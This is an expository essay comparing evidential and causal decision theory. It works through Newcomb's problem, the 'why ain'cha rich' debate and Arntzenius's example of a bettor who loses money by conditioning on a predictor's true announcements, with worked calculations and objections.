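# Evidential decision theory in repeated choices where the agent's own choices are predicted

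## What does evidential decision theory tell an agent to do?

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), a rational agent should choose the act with the highest expected value, calculated using the probabilities of outcomes conditional on her performing that act. Loosely, she should do what she would be most glad to learn she had done. Under its main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), she should consider only what each act would cause, and ignore what the act merely indicates about things it cannot affect.

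EDT and CDT recommend the same choice in most ordinary decisions. They can differ when something has predicted the agent's choice, because her choice is then evidence about a past she can no longer change. In the best-known case of this kind, agents who follow EDT end up much richer than those who follow CDT. In certain repeated choices, though, an agent who follows EDT seems to lose money round after round while one who follows CDT gains, and philosophers disagree about whether those losses count against EDT.

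### Credence, utility and conditioning

A *credence*, or subjective probability, measures how confident someone is of a claim on a scale from 0 to 1. A *utility* measures how much they want an outcome. The philosopher Ahmed combines the two in *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021), using the example of a bet on one of two racehorses. The bettor has a credence of 0.75 that Red Cadeaux will win and 0.25 that Dunaden will. A winning bet on Red Cadeaux has a utility of 8 for him, a winning bet on Dunaden 10, and a losing bet on either 0. The expected value of a bet is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability, which is 6 for Red Cadeaux and 2.5 for Dunaden. So he should back Red Cadeaux, even though he would prefer to win a bet on Dunaden.

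The *conditional probability* of a claim S given another claim A is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of A. In effect, it is how likely S is once we rule out every possibility where A is false. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. The probability that it lands heads on its second toss is 3/4. Given that it lands heads on the first toss, this rises to 5/6, because a first head makes it more likely that the coin is two-headed, even though the first toss doesn't affect the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses a similar coin to show that one event can be evidence for another without influencing it.

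*Conditioning* means replacing a claim's probability with its probability given some other claim. Someone who watches the first toss land heads conditions on what she saw, and her credence in a second head goes from 3/4 to 5/6. Both theories accept conditioning as a way of learning. EDT also has the agent condition on her own acts while she is deciding. She supposes that she does A, looks at how probable the outcomes are on that supposition, then does the same for B. Causal theorists object to this second use. Anything the agent learns before she chooses also changes the probabilities she gets when she supposes an act.

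### Two ways to weigh an act

To compare the theories exactly, we need the idea of a *causal situation*, which is a full account of how the things an agent cares about depend on what she does now. David Lewis, one of the founders of CDT, called it a dependency hypothesis. For example, a student deciding whether to study for an exam might be in a causal situation where she would pass either way, one where she would pass only if she studied, or one where she would fail either way. Studying may well cause her to pass, but it can't affect which situation she is in, because that depends on the exam and on her, and is already settled.

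Write K for a causal situation, P(K) for the agent's credence in it, and u(A & K) for the utility of doing A in that situation (an expected utility, if the situation leaves something to chance). The evidential value V and the causal value U of an act A are then

$$V(A) = \sum_{K} P(K \mid A)\, u(A \,\&\, K)$$

$$U(A) = \sum_{K} P(K)\, u(A \,\&\, K)$$

According to EDT, an agent should maximise V, and according to CDT, it should maximise U. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) compares the rules in much this form. They differ only in how they weight each causal situation: V uses its probability given the act, while U uses its unconditional probability.

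V and U agree whenever the act is no evidence about K, because P(K | A) then equals P(K). Suppose the student gives the three situations credences of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, passing is worth 100 to her, and studying costs her 10. If she studies, she passes in the first two situations, for an expected value of 80 − 10 = 70. If she doesn't, she passes only in the first, for an expected value of 30. As long as whether she studies is no evidence about which situation she is in, V and U both take these values. U includes the full causal effect of studying, because it counts the second situation, where she passes only if she studies.

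The two rules differ in how much causal information they require. V is the same however one divides up the possibilities, as Gallow points out in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, but U can change with the division. In the racehorse example, suppose the bettor divides the possibilities into "my bet wins" and "my bet loses". If the bet wins, Dunaden pays 10 and Red Cadeaux pays 8; if it loses, both pay 0. Weighting these payoffs by unconditional credences puts Dunaden ahead however small the chance of winning, which is absurd for a bettor who thinks Red Cadeaux three times as likely to win the race. U goes wrong here because whether the bet wins depends on which horse he backs, so "my bet wins" is not a causal situation. V uses the probability of winning given a bet on Red Cadeaux, which is 0.75, so its value for that bet is still 6.

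Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, uses a different sporting bet to draw the same lesson, and describes EDT and CDT as two repairs for one problem. CDT privileges a particular way of dividing up the possibilities. EDT switches to conditional probabilities and then needs no privileged division, nor any mention of causes. (CDT is really a family of theories, whose members describe causal situations in different ways. The formula for U above is Lewis's.)

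### Newcomb's problem

In 1969, Robert Nozick published the standard case in which the two rules recommend different choices. He named it after William Newcomb, the physicist who devised it. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone, or both. A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that she would take only that box, and left the box empty if it forecast that she would take both. She knows all of this.

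| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

There are two causal situations here, the million being there and the million not being there. Let utility be money, and let the predictor be 90% reliable, meaning that whichever choice she makes, the probability that the predictor foresaw it is 0.9. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, does the sums for this version:

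V(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

EDT therefore recommends taking one box, and by a wide margin. It would still do so if the predictor were right only 50.1% of the time, because taking one box has the higher V whenever it raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001.

For U, let p be the agent's credence that the million is there. One box is worth $1,000,000 × p. Both boxes are worth that plus $1,000. If p is one half, the figures are $500,000 and $501,000; for any other p the totals move together and the gap stays at $1,000. CDT recommends taking both boxes. (What p ought to be is a slippery matter, since the more confident the agent becomes that she will take both boxes, the less likely she should think the million. In Newcomb's problem this is harmless because the gap is fixed. In other cases it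 isn't, and Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, counts four different verdicts among causal theorists on what to do then.)

Both evidential and causal decision theory can be made to sound like common sense. Isaacs and Levinstein reject EDT but present its case fairly. On this view, an agent who wants to know how well she would do by performing A should consider only the possibilities where she performs A, and the probability of K among those is P(K | A). The causal theorist answers that the money is already either in the box or not, and nothing the agent does now will change that. Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, a reprint of a 1981 article, objected that the evidential rule recommends "managing the news", that is, choosing acts because they are good news about things the agent has no control over.

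### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Evidential theorists have a good reply. They ask why, if CDT is a good theory, its followers end up with less money. One-boxers mostly get a million dollars and two-boxers mostly get a thousand, and everyone, including the two-boxers, could predict this.

For a single play the retort is weak, since one lucky two-boxer could walk off with $1,001,000. Appealing to expected winnings instead begs the question, as Wells points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, because the "expected return" of $900,000 is just another name for V, and whether a rational agent maximises V is the point at issue. Repetition helps the evidential theorist here. Wells imagines two agents, Eva and Casey, who face the boxes every month for years, Eva always taking one and Casey always taking both. He stipulates that they forget earlier rounds and treat each choice as a one-off, so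 that they face the same decision each time. By the law of large numbers, each agent's average winnings approach the V of the option she takes. After a hundred months, if the predictor's errors are independent of one another, Eva's average will very probably be within $60,000 of $900,000, and Casey's within $60,000 of $101,000. Comparing these averages doesn't require accepting any theory of rational choice. The argument can then take the gap between them as a fact and explain it by saying that Eva is following good advice and Casey bad.

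The averages track V because Eva takes one box in every round, so the million turns up at about the rate of its probability *given* one-boxing. It turns up far less often in Casey's rounds. According to Arntzenius, an agent who maximises U also maximises her average winnings if her acts are uncorrelated with the causal situations and her credences match the actual frequencies. Newcomb's problem is designed so that the agent's acts are correlated with the causal situations.

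Causal decision theorists also use that correlation to defend two-boxing. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), replied that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million available by the time they chose. The riches were "reserved for the irrational". He took this idea from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who had concluded that if a good enough predictor chooses to reward irrationality, irrational people will do well.

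Wells strengthens the reply with a variant in which the million goes in the box for people with blue eyes, whatever they are likely to choose. Blue-eyed people happen to take one box, and green-eyed people take both. The blue-eyed people get rich, but nobody thinks they chose well, since each of them left $1,000 behind every month. EDT also recommends taking both boxes if the agent knows her own eye colour, because she has already conditioned on it and her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box. Wells thinks the predictor in Newcomb's problem similarly favours people with whatever brain trait goes with one-boxing. On this view, Eva is richer than Casey because she had more money available to her.

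This reply seems to me-too strong a comparison to some evidential theorists, who doubt that Casey lacked the opportunity in any sense that matters.

They think the comparison with eye colour proves too much. Ahmed, in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, calls the reply the "opportunity defence" and argues that some philosophers cannot consistently use it because of their claims about opportunity in debates over free will. Bales (2018), in *Richness and rationality*, holds that the argument from riches leaves the dispute over CDT unresolved.

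Lewis asked only whether evidential theorists had to accept Gibbard and Harper's moral. He concluded that they didn't, and called the result a standoff. Suppose the predictor announces that he will now put the million in the box only if he forecasts that the agent will make the choice EDT counts as *irrational*. If that choice is taking both boxes, then taking both is excellent evidence of a million, so it has the higher V and EDT counts it as rational after all. Supposing that the irrational choice is taking one box leads to the same contradiction. No predictor can therefore carry out this policy on an agent who believes the announcement. An evidential agent thus never expects, at the moment of choice, that the option she rejects is the richly rewarded one, whereas a causal agent facing Newcomb's boxes does.

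His proof covers what the agent expects when she chooses, but not what she could have foreseen before she received some piece of news. The cases below depend on this difference. Arntzenius designed the first to show that the question "why aren't you rich?", usually put to causal theorists, can also be put to evidential theorists. In it, a bettor hears a true forecast about each of her bets, follows EDT every time, and foreseeably grows poorer while a causal bettor grows richer.

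## How does an evidential bettor lose money over a series of games?

Arntzenius calls his bettor Mary. She has to bet on each of a long series of baseball games between the New York Yankees and the Boston Red Sox, and she is convinced that the Yankees will win 90% of them. She can't sit a game out. Each time she must choose one of two bets:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| She backs the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
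| She backs the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

We again treat utility as money. As Wells describes the bets, a Yankees backer risks $2 to win $1, and a Red Sox backer risks $1 to win $2. Those odds would be fair if the Yankees won two games in three, but they win nine in ten. The Yankees bet is worth 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × (−$2) = $0.70 on average, while the Red Sox bet is worth 0.1 × $2 + 0.9 × (−$1) = −$0.70. Mary's bet doesn't affect the game and, so far, isn't evidence about it. V and U are therefore equal for each bet, and under both EDT and CDT she should back the Yankees every time.

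Arntzenius then adds a predictor, which perfectly foresees both Mary's choices and the results of the games. Just before each bet, it announces whether she will win or lose the bet, but not which team will win. Mary knows that these announcements are always true.

### Mary's calculations

Mary conditions on the announcement before she chooses. To follow her reasoning, it helps to list the payoffs by whether her bet wins, instead of by which team wins. Chris Leong, in *Oracle predictions don’t apply to non-existent worlds*, a forum post about this case, quotes such a table from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith:

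| | Her bet wins | Her bet loses |
|---|---|---|
| She backs the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| She backs the Red Sox | +$2 | −$1 |

Suppose she hears "you will win". Given this announcement and a bet on the Yankees, she is certain that the Yankees will win. Given the same announcement and a bet on the Red Sox, she is certain that the Red Sox will win. So

V(Yankees) = 1 × $1 + 0 × (−$2) = $1

V(Red Sox) = 1 × $2 + 0 × (−$1) = $2

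If she hears "you will lose", she is certain that whichever team she backs will lose:

V(Yankees) = 0 × $1 + 1 × (−$2) = −$2

V(Red Sox) = 0 × $2 + 1 × (−$1) = −$1

The Red Sox bet is a dollar better in both cases, so Mary backs the Red Sox before every game. She still believes that the Yankees win 90% of the games, but that figure doesn't enter into any of the four sums, because her bet and a true announcement together already fix the result. If the Yankees won 99% of the games, she would bet the same way and lose even more.

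A bettor who weighted "my bet wins" and "my bet loses" by unconditional credences, as in the racehorse example, would back the Red Sox every time, even with no predictor. EDT normally avoids that mistake. But once Mary has heard an announcement, following EDT correctly leads her to place the same losing bets.

### One hundred games

Take a run of 100 games in which the Yankees win exactly 90. Mary backs the Red Sox throughout, so the predictor can only truthfully tell her that she will win before the 10 games that the Red Sox win. Before the other 90 it tells her that she will lose. Compare her with someone who backs the Yankees in all 100 games and hears announcements about his own bets:

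| | Mary (always Red Sox) | Yankees backer |
|---|---|---|
| 90 games the Yankees win | hears "lose", loses $1 each time: −$90 | hears "win", wins $1 each time: +$90 |
| 10 games the Red Sox win | hears "win", wins $2 each time: +$20 | hears "lose", loses $2 each time: −$20 |
| Total | −$70 | +$70 |

Before every game, the predictor tells each bettor whether their bet will win. The two bettors always hear opposite announcements because they bet on opposite teams. Their bets are also the two sides of a single wager, so if Mary and the Yankees backer were betting against each other, he would win the $70 she loses.

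Mary's actual loss would vary a little, since each extra Red Sox win improves her total by $3. If the games are independent, her loss over 100 games will very probably be between $50 and $90. To finish ahead, she would need the Red Sox to win at least 34 games, and she expects them to win about 10.

Before the first game, Mary would much rather back the Yankees every time, but she can foresee that she won't. Once she hears whether she will win or lose her bet, she will prefer to back the Red Sox. If she has heard that she will win, backing them doubles her winnings, and if she has heard that she will lose, it halves her loss. She can therefore predict the switch without knowing which announcement she will hear. As Arntzenius remarks, she would do far better to ignore the announcements, but EDT doesn't allow her to ignore something she knows.

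### The causal bettor

Arntzenius compares Mary with a causal decision theorist who hears the same kind of announcement. The causal situations are "the Yankees win" and "the Red Sox win", since no bet can affect the game. The causal bettor weights them by how likely he thinks they are, without supposing that he has placed either bet:

U(Yankees) = 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × (−$2) = $0.70

U(Red Sox) = 0.9 × (−$1) + 0.1 × $2 = −$0.70

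Both theories gave these same values before the predictor was introduced. The announcement doesn't change them because, as Wells explains, it is not on its own evidence about who will win the game. "You will win your bet" is true if he backs the Yankees and they win, or if he backs the Red Sox and they win. His credence in a Yankees victory stays at 0.9, so he backs the Yankees whichever announcement he hears and makes about $70 per 100 games.

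This works only if he doesn't have much of an opinion about which bet he is going to place. If he were sure that he would back the Yankees and then heard that he would lose, he could infer that the Red Sox were going to win. In a footnote, Arntzenius assumes that the bettor doesn't know he is a causal decision theorist, and has no credences at all about which bet he will place. (A credence of one half in each bet would serve equally well. If he also thinks that his bet is independent of the game, conditioning on either announcement then leaves the Yankees at exactly 0.9.)

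Wells doubts that a causal bettor who understands himself can meet this condition. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, object that the example is subtly incoherent and that Arntzenius averages the returns over the wrong set of bets.

The footnote's assumption affects what CDT recommends, but not the $70, which goes to anyone who backs the Yankees every time, whatever their reason. Mary's calculation doesn't need a similar assumption, because V depends on the probability of each result *given* a bet and an announcement. That probability is the same however likely she thinks she is to place the bet, provided she gives it some chance.

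### How reliable does the predictor have to be?

Arntzenius makes his predictor perfect, but the case doesn't require this. Although he gives no threshold, we can calculate from his payoffs how reliable the predictor must be before EDT recommends betting on the Red Sox.

Suppose that the announcement is right with probability r, whichever bet Mary places and whichever team wins. Let o = r/(1 − r), the number of times the predictor is right for each time it is wrong. Before any announcement, the odds that a Yankees bet will win are 9 to 1. When Mary hears "you will win", those odds are multiplied by o and become 9o to 1. The odds for a Red Sox bet start at 1 to 9 and become o to 9. Turning these back into probabilities, the Yankees bet is more likely to win than the Red Sox bet by

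$$\frac{9o}{9o+1} - \frac{o}{o+9} = \frac{80o}{9o^2+82o+9}$$

How large does this advantage have to be to keep Mary on the Yankees? For either bet, winning is $3 better than losing. The Red Sox bet pays $1 more than the Yankees bet if both win, and costs $1 less if both lose. So the Yankees bet has to be more likely to win by at least a third to make up that dollar. EDT backs the Red Sox when

$$\frac{80o}{9o^2+82o+9} < \frac{1}{3}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad 9o^2 - 158o + 9 > 0$$

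For a predictor that is right more often than not, this means that o must be above about 17.5, and r above about 0.946. "You will lose" gives the same threshold. It divides the odds by o instead of multiplying them, and the difference between the two probabilities comes out as the same fraction. (A predictor that was wrong more than 94.6% of the time would have the same effect, since Mary could simply reverse whatever it told her.)

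The table below gives the values in dollars at several levels of reliability.

| Predictor is right | After "win": Yankees, Red Sox | After "lose": Yankees, Red Sox | Mary backs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0.70, −0.70 | 0.70, −0.70 | Yankees |
| 90% | 0.96, 0.50 | −0.50, −0.96 | Yankees |
| 95% | 0.98, 1.04 | −1.04, −0.98 | Red Sox |
| 99% | 1.00, 1.75 | −1.75, −1.00 | Red Sox |
| 100% | 1.00, 2.00 | −2.00, −1.00 | Red Sox |

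When the predictor is right 50% of the time, its announcement carries no information, and each bet has the same expected value as it would without the announcement. At 90%, the predictor is as reliable as the Yankees. If Mary hears "you will win" and supposes that she bets on the Red Sox, the announcement and the team's poor record cancel out, leaving her with an even chance of winning, which isn't enough to make her prefer the Red Sox. At 95%, she values the Red Sox bet about 5 cents more than the Yankees bet. Her average result then falls from a gain of 70 cents a game to a loss of 70 cents, so improving the predictor's accuracy from 94% to 95% costs her $1.40 a game.

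In Newcomb's problem, EDT recommended one box even with a predictor that was right 50.1% of the time, because the million was so much larger than the thousand. Mary's predictor has to be much more accurate, because its accuracy has to outweigh the Yankees' record with the help of only a dollar's difference in the payoffs. By the same calculation, the threshold is about 87% if the Yankees win 80% of their games, and about 99.5% if they win 99%.

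### What is odd about the announcement

Much of this case is ordinary. Bookmakers often offer odds that a well-informed bettor can beat, and a long record can show that one team usually wins, although winning nine games in ten would be remarkable in baseball. The announcer is strange, partly because it can see the future.

An ordinary tipster with perfect foresight would tell Mary which team was going to win. She would then back that team, making $1 in each of the 90 games the Yankees won and $2 in each of the 10 they lost, for a total of $110, compared with $70 if she had no information. Arntzenius's predictor instead tells her something about her bet and the result combined. A commenter on Leong's post compares a sane oracle, which tells you that your taxi will arrive in one minute, with a weird one, which tells you that you will grab your coat in time for the taxi. The weird oracle's forecast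 is partly about what you will do after hearing it.

Such a predictor can't make a true announcement to every bettor before every game. Leong describes a bettor who would back the Red Sox on hearing "you will win" and the Yankees on hearing "you will lose". Both announcements would be false whenever the Yankees are going to win, so the predictor would have to keep quiet before the nine games in ten that they win. Mary backs the Red Sox whatever she hears, so exactly one of the two announcements is true before each game, and the predictor can make that one. The same goes for anyone who always backs the Yankees.

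Leong thinks the evidential reasoning about this case mistakenly assumes that the announcement would also hold for the bet Mary doesn't place. The predictor has to be right only about what actually happens. Suppose the Yankees are about to win, and Mary hears "you will lose" because she is about to back the Red Sox. If she had backed the Yankees instead, she would have won, and the announcement would have been false.

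He is right about what would have happened, and a causal theorist would agree. But EDT evaluates the bet by the probability that the Yankees win given that Mary backs them and has heard that she will lose. If she is certain that the predictor is right, that probability is zero. She has applied EDT correctly, so if there is a mistake, it lies in using that probability to decide what to do.

Another commenter suggests replacing the predictor with someone who promises to fix the game so that Mary wins her bet, or so that she loses it. She should then back the Red Sox after either promise, under CDT as well, because the fixer would arrange the result depending on which team she backed. Arntzenius's predictor doesn't fix the games, and the Yankees win 90% of them whichever team she backs. But given her bet and what she has been told, the results are exactly as probable as they would be with a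 fixer, so EDT still favors backing the Red Sox.

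## Why does free and true information make an evidential agent's choice worse?

The announcements Mary hears are true and free, yet she would be $1.40 a game better off without them. Before an announcement she prefers to bet on the Yankees, but after either "you will win" or "you will lose" she prefers the Red Sox. This reversal is possible because of how EDT values a bet before the announcement. It averages the bet's values after the two announcements, but it weights the announcements differently for each bet. The Yankees bet can therefore have the higher average even though the Red Sox bet has the higher value after either announcement.

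### The reversal

Write I for an announcement, and V(A & I) for what bet A is worth to Mary once she has conditioned on I. Before she hears anything, the value of A is

$$V(A) = \sum_{I} P(I \mid A)\, V(A \,\&\, I)$$

The weight on each announcement is its probability *given the bet*. If Mary backs the Yankees, the probability that she hears "you will win" is 0.9, because the announcement is always true and the Yankees win 90% of the games. If she backs the Red Sox, it is only 0.1. So

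V(Yankees) = 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × (−$2) = $0.70

V(Red Sox) = 0.1 × $2 + 0.9 × (−$1) = −$0.70

The Yankees bet comes out ahead only because it usually goes with the good announcement. To see this, give "you will win" the same weight w for both bets:

Yankees: w × $1 + (1 − w) × (−$2) = 3w − 2

Red Sox: w × $2 + (1 − w) × (−$1) = 3w − 1

Now the Red Sox bet leads by $1 whatever w is.

If w is Mary's credence that she will hear "you will win", she should expect to value the bets at these two figures after the announcement. If she thinks she is equally likely to place either bet, w is 0.5, and she expects to value the Yankees bet at −$0.50 and the Red Sox bet at $0.50. If she is almost sure that she will back the Red Sox, w is about 0.1 and the figures are −$1.70 and −$0.70. Red Sox backers do average −$0.70, but nobody averages −$1.70, because a Yankees backer would have to hear "you will win"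 only one time in ten to do so.

In general, the gap between the value Mary expects to put on A later and the value she puts on it now is

$$\sum_{I} \left[ P(I) - P(I \mid A) \right] V(A \,\&\, I)$$

This is zero if the act is no evidence about what she will learn, that is, if P(I | A) = P(I) for every I. When that holds for all her options, conditioning is harmless on average, and she can't prefer A now while foreseeing that she will prefer B whatever she learns, because the same weights P(I) apply to both.

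The ordinary tipster who names the winning team meets this condition, because he says "Yankees" before 90% of the games whichever bet Mary is going to place. Arntzenius's predictor doesn't meet it. A predictor that fails the condition can reverse Mary's choice, but it won't always do so. For example, if the predictor is right 90% of the time, the probability that Mary hears "you will win" is 0.82 if she bets on the Yankees and 0.18 if she bets on the Red Sox, yet she still backs the Yankees after either announcement.

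Under EDT, an option can be better on each of two suppositions and still be worse overall. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better whether or not the million is there, yet EDT recommends taking only one. Mary reasons the same way before the announcement. Once she has heard it, she knows which supposition is true and compares her options only under that one.

### Pooled and split tables

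Statisticians know this pattern as *Simpson's paradox*: a comparison that comes out one way in a whole population comes out the other way in every part of it. Arntzenius considers a population in which half the bettors always back the Yankees and half always back the Red Sox. Take 100 bets of each kind, and sort them by the announcement that came before:

| | Yankees bets | Red Sox bets |
|---|---|---|
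| After "you will win" | 90 bets, average +$1 | 10 bets, average +$2 |
| After "you will lose" | 10 bets, average −$2 | 90 bets, average −$1 |
| All bets | 100 bets, average +$0.70 | 100 bets, average −$0.70 |

The Red Sox bets do better in each of the first two rows and worse in the last.

Sometimes an agent should go by the split figures. For example, one hospital might treat 90 severe cases and 10 mild ones, and save 45 of the severe cases and all of the mild ones, so that 55 of its 100 patients live. Its neighbour might treat 10 severe cases and 90 mild ones, and save 4 of the severe cases and 81 of the mild ones, or 85 patients in all. The first hospital has the worse overall survival rate but the better rate for both kinds of patient. A patient should choose it, because how ill he is doesn't depend on which hospital he goes to.

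Mary's table is different because the row a bet belongs to depends partly on the bet. In each of the 90 games where a Red Sox bet followed "you will lose", the bettor would have won a dollar by backing the Yankees. He would not have lost $2 like the Yankees backers in his row, because they were betting on the 10 games that the Red Sox won.

Sorting the bets in this way also creates a correlation. In the population as a whole, the Yankees win 90% of the games whichever team people back, so the bets and the results are uncorrelated. Among the bets that follow "you will win", the Yankees win whenever people bet on them and lose whenever people bet on the Red Sox. Among those that follow "you will lose", the reverse is true. Statisticians call this *selection bias*, or *collider bias* when, as here, the selection depends on two things. If a college admits only applicants who are good at mathematics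 or music, its students who are bad at mathematics will all be good at music, even if the two talents are unrelated among the applicants. Mary's bet doesn't cause the announcement, which comes first. But the predictor bases the announcement on both her coming bet and the result, which is enough to correlate the two among bets that follow the same announcement.

The correlation within each row is real. If a bystander hears the predictor tell Mary she will lose, and then sees her back the Red Sox, he can put his savings on the Yankees. He gets rich using the same conditional probabilities as Mary because he is predicting the game from a bet that somebody else has already placed, whereas she is using them to decide which bet to place.

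It doesn't follow that one should always use the pooled figures. If we sort 100 one-boxers and 100 two-boxers by what is in the opaque box, the two-boxers are $1,000 ahead in each row, but with a 90% reliable predictor the one-boxers are $799,000 ahead on average overall. Here the causal theorist relies on the comparison within each row. He sorts by causal situations, which the act can't affect and which settle what each act would bring. The contents of the box qualify, and so does the winner of the game. "My bet wins" doesn't qualify, because the bet helps to settle it. The announcement doesn't qualify either, because although Mary can't affect something already in the past, it doesn't settle what each bet would bring.

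Arntzenius doesn't object to every correlation between acts and causal situations. He recommends that in normal circumstances one choose causal situations one expects to be uncorrelated with one's acts, but he makes an exception for Newcomb's problem. He therefore can't rest his case against EDT on the correlation alone, and rests it instead on a principle about changing one's mind.

### Weak Desire Reflection

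The principle begins with belief. Bas van Fraassen proposed that a rational agent's credence in a claim should equal the credence she expects to have in it later, on average. Someone who is certain that by tonight she will be 80% confident of rain should be 80% confident now. Arntzenius calls this Belief Reflection, and proposes a counterpart for desire:

$$\text{Des}_{\text{now}}(A) = E\left[\text{Des}_{\text{later}}(A)\right]$$

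An agent should find an option as desirable now as she expects to find it later. Her tastes may still change, so she can prefer bananas today and know that she will prefer oranges tomorrow. But she should not prefer a banana for tomorrow's lunch if she knows that tomorrow morning she will prefer an orange for that lunch.

Arntzenius gives an example of how a violation could cost you money. You have a standing order for orange juice. Today you would pay 10 cents to get coffee instead two days from now, but you know that tomorrow you will want to pay 10 cents to switch back. A merchant can collect 20 cents from you and deliver the orange juice you would have had anyway. Arntzenius admits that you could foresee this and refuse the first switch, but he still finds the foreseeable change of mind worrying.

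His argument against EDT needs only a weaker version, *Weak Desire Reflection*, on which an agent should never violate the principle merely because she has conditioned on evidence. He defends it by asking us to imagine a friend who starts with your credences and utilities and then learns something more. The friend can't pass on the information but can advise you what to do, and you should surely take the advice. If your future self differs from you only in having learned more, she is in the friend's position, so you should trust her view of your options too.

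Suppose that in the betting series the predictor whispers each announcement about Mary's bet to such a friend, who may tell her only which team to back. If he evaluates her options by EDT, then before every game he will tell her to back the Red Sox. She loses 70 cents a game on average if she takes his advice, and gains 70 cents if she backs the Yankees instead. An evidential Mary would ignore the advice, because it is the same every time and so she learns nothing from it, and without hearing the announcement she prefers the Yankees. If she heard the announcement herself, however, she would back the Red Sox, as he advised.

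As derived above, the trouble arises because Belief Reflection holds for unconditional credences, as long as the agent learns by conditioning, but not for credences conditional on an act. The expected later value of P(O | A), for some outcome O, is the sum over I of P(I) × P(O | A & I). This need not equal P(O | A), because the weights are P(I) instead of P(I | A). EDT uses conditional credences to value acts, so those values can change in a direction the agent foresees.

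Causal values don't drift in this way. Suppose that causal situations are described so finely that an act and a situation together fix the outcome. Then information can't change the value of an act in a situation, only the agent's credences in the situations. By Belief Reflection, these credences average out to what they were before, so the causal value of each act also averages out to what it was before.

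Suppose a causal bettor gives himself an 80% chance of backing the Yankees and thinks his bet is independent of the game. The chance that he hears "you will win" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If he hears it, his credence in a Yankees victory rises to 0.72/0.74, about 97%, and the causal value of the Yankees bet rises to about $0.92. If he hears "you will lose", his credence falls to 0.18/0.26, about 69%, and the value falls to about $0.08. The two values, weighted by 0.74 and 0.26, average $0.70, which is the value he gave the bet at the start.

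Some causal situations leave the outcome to chance. Arntzenius shows that the result still holds if each situation fixes the chances of the outcomes given each act, the agent knows those chances and matches her credences to them, and the information concerns only the world before she acts. He takes this as a reason to describe causal situations in fine detail.

However, an agent can satisfy Weak Desire Reflection and still bet badly. Arntzenius points out that any rule using only unconditional credences will satisfy it, including that of the confused bettor who treats "my bet wins" and "my bet loses" as his situations. This bettor prefers the Red Sox by exactly a dollar both before and after the announcement, and he loses 70 cents a game. So the principle is at most a test of consistency over time, which Mary fails and he passes.

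### What an evidentialist can say against the principle

An evidentialist might reply that some sensible attitudes violate the principle. *Regrets?* (2009), a blog post about Arntzenius's paper, gives hope as an example. Suppose you faced Newcomb's boxes yesterday, can't remember what you did, and care only about money. You should hope that you took one box, because then there is probably a million dollars in your account. But you know that at breakfast someone will tell you what was in the opaque box, and that whatever you hear, you will then hope you took both. You can foresee that your hopes will reverse, yet there seems to be nothing wrong with them. The argument from the better-informed friend would apply equally well to these hopes, since he knows more than you do about what is worth hoping for. If the argument fails for hope, we need some further reason to think it is sound for the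 kind of desire that guides action.

In *Desire Reflection*, Schwarz goes further and rejects Arntzenius's principle using a case with no predictor. A lottery ticket costs $1 and gives Mary a 50% chance of winning $1,000. If she doesn't buy one, an administrative error still gives her a 0.01% chance of winning. Obviously she should buy one. Later, she has forgotten whether she did, and she learns whether she won. Whether she won or lost, she will hope that she didn't buy a ticket, because she would then be $1 better off. She could have foreseen this, and buying was still right.

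I think the lottery shows that a foreseeable reversal in evidential value needn't mean the original choice was a mistake. But a causal theorist who learns that she won will think that she probably bought a ticket and would probably have won nothing without one, so buying still looks good by her measure. Arntzenius can therefore say that the reversal is one more symptom of measuring desirability by V.

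The timing also matters. Mary learns the lottery result after buying the ticket, when her hopes can no longer lead her to lose money, whereas in the betting series the announcement comes before the bet.

Schwarz suggests a different principle, closer to van Fraassen's own: an agent should find A desirable to some degree now, *given* that she will later find it desirable to that degree. EDT satisfies this principle. If Mary supposes that she will later value the Yankees bet at $1, she is supposing that she will hear "you will win", and on that supposition the bet is already worth $1 to her. But she also satisfies the principle in the betting series, where she loses 70 cents a game, so it is too weak to identify what goes wrong there.

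Causal theorists can also regret their choices. Arntzenius discusses a case of Andy Egan's in which Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Johnny assigns a utility of 10 to killing them without dying himself, −100 to dying, and 0 to not pressing. He thinks there is only a 1% chance that he is a psychopath, so the causal value of pressing is 8.9. But he also thinks that only a psychopath would be likely to press the button, so the chance that he is one, given that he presses, is 90%. Once he is sure that he will press, the causal value of pressing falls to −89, and he regrets his decision before he has carried it out.

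This doesn't contradict the proof about averages. For Johnny's credences to be consistent, he must initially give himself only a 1 in 90 chance of pressing. Averaging −89 and 10 with weights of 1/90 and 89/90 gives 8.9 again. His values don't change on average, but he still regrets his decision, and Arntzenius amends CDT because of this. An evidentialist can fairly say that neither theory, as it stands, ensures freedom from regret.

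The remaining question, from *Regrets?*, is why foreseeable reversals should matter for action in particular. The betting series suggests an answer that doesn't depend on the friend. When the reversal comes before the choice, the agent acts on it, and judging by her earlier view, she would pay to prevent it.

### Good's theorem

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why we should prefer to act on probabilities based on more evidence. Ten years later the statistician I. J. Good answered with a short proof that free information never lowers the expected value of a choice made by an agent who maximises expected utility. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) describes earlier versions of the proof by Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

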